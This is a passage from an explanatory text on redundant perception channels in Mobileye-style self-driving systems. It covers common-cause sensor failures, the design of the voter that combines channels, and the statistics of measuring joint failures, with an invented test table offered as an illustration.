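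The strongest part of Mobileye's argument is its use of different sensors. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and a metal plate on the road can confuse radar without affecting a camera. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two methods with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If no scene is hard for both the camera channel and the radar and lidar channel, the two never fail together.

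In practice the two subsystems' errors overlap. A child behind a parked van is invisible to every sensor, and fog can degrade both cameras and lidar. The sensors also share hardware. The ID. Buzz AD carries cameras, radar and lidar in a combined roof module, and a final production step calibrates them. A knock to the module, a power fault or a calibration mistake could therefore affect both subsystems. The safety case needs to rule out these common-cause failures separately, as an operator must for events that affect a whole fleet, such as a power cut.

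The channels' software may also share causes of error. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe one large "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for Mobileye's different products, and automatic labelling that reduces human work. They do not say that the same teacher or labels serve both the camera subsystem and the radar and lidar subsystem. If the subsystems did share a teacher or labels, both could miss an object that the teacher had never learned to recognise. An assessor should therefore ask where each channel's labels came from.

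### Why the voter needs care

A voter can compare "brake" with "do not brake", but most outputs of a driving system are positions, shapes or paths. Suppose the car must brake if an obstacle is less than 25 metres away, and three channels measure 24.9, 25.1 and 25.2 metres. All three are accurate, yet they lead to different decisions. The voter therefore needs a tolerance, and choosing it involves the same tradeoff as choosing a monitor's threshold.

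Channels can also differ because their measurements were taken at different times. At 20 metres per second, an image that is 50 milliseconds older than a lidar measurement shows an obstacle one metre too far away. Averaging the channels' outputs can also be dangerous. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average path leads straight into it. The guardian in Mobileye's scheme avoids averaging by accepting or rejecting one complete proposal, but nothing checks the fallback's proposal before the car uses it.

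Written answers are even harder to compare. Two correct summaries of a report may have no sentence in common, so the system needs another model to decide whether they agree. That model can also make mistakes, and may make the same ones as the models it compares.

The voter, the software that combines the channels, can also fail by itself. If it fails dangerously once in a million hours, the car will fail dangerously at least that often, even if the channels never fail together. The same applies to everything after the voter, such as the brakes and the software that plans the car's movements. Developers therefore try to keep the voter simple enough to verify by conventional means, as they do with a guard.

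### Counting joint failures

Two accuracy figures of 99 per cent are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 1 per cent. To find the real rate, the developer has to run both channels on the same inputs and count the cases in which both are wrong. An invented test with 100,000 obstacles might produce these results:

| | Radar and lidar detect | Radar and lidar miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 98,200 | 800 |
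| Camera misses | 800 | 200 |

Each channel missed 1,000 obstacles in the test, and 200 of these were missed by both. If the channels' errors were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 10. The developer can therefore claim that adding the second channel reduces misses about fivefold, not a hundredfold. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the reduction is between about fourfold and sixfold if the obstacles are independent of each other. Several images of the same obstacle should count as one test.

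As with injected faults, the developer can also support a claim with a long run of tests without a joint failure. At 95 per cent confidence, showing that joint failures occur on no more than 1 in 10,000 obstacles takes about 30,000 obstacles, and showing that the system meets Weast's target takes about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would need more than eight years to drive them. The developer could instead examine only the camera's failures and check how often the other subsystem fails at the same moment. To meet the target, it may do so in no more than about one in 1,000 camera failures, and showing this takes about 3,000 camera failures without a joint one. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, collecting that many again takes 30 million hours. The saving in Weast's calculation therefore comes entirely from assuming independence, and checking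 that assumption by driving takes as many hours as testing the two subsystems together.

A developer can reduce the work by counting smaller errors, such as missing an obstacle for half a second, which happen far more often than failures that would cause a crash. This requires evidence that the smaller errors coincide about as often as the dangerous ones. The developer can also save work by replaying recordings through both channels after every software update, provided the recordings come from cars with both sets of sensors. Mobileye has billions of miles of driver-assistance data, but a recording without lidar cannot show whether lidar would have missed the same object.

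The correct answers must also come from a source that does not depend on either channel. Mobileye's automatic labelling can use a powerful lidar and later images of the same scene, which gives better labels than a car could produce while driving. However, an object that the labelling lidar also misses may never be counted. People can check a sample of the recordings, especially those made in rain, fog or at night, when shared misses are most likely. The developer should report joint failures separately for each of these conditions.
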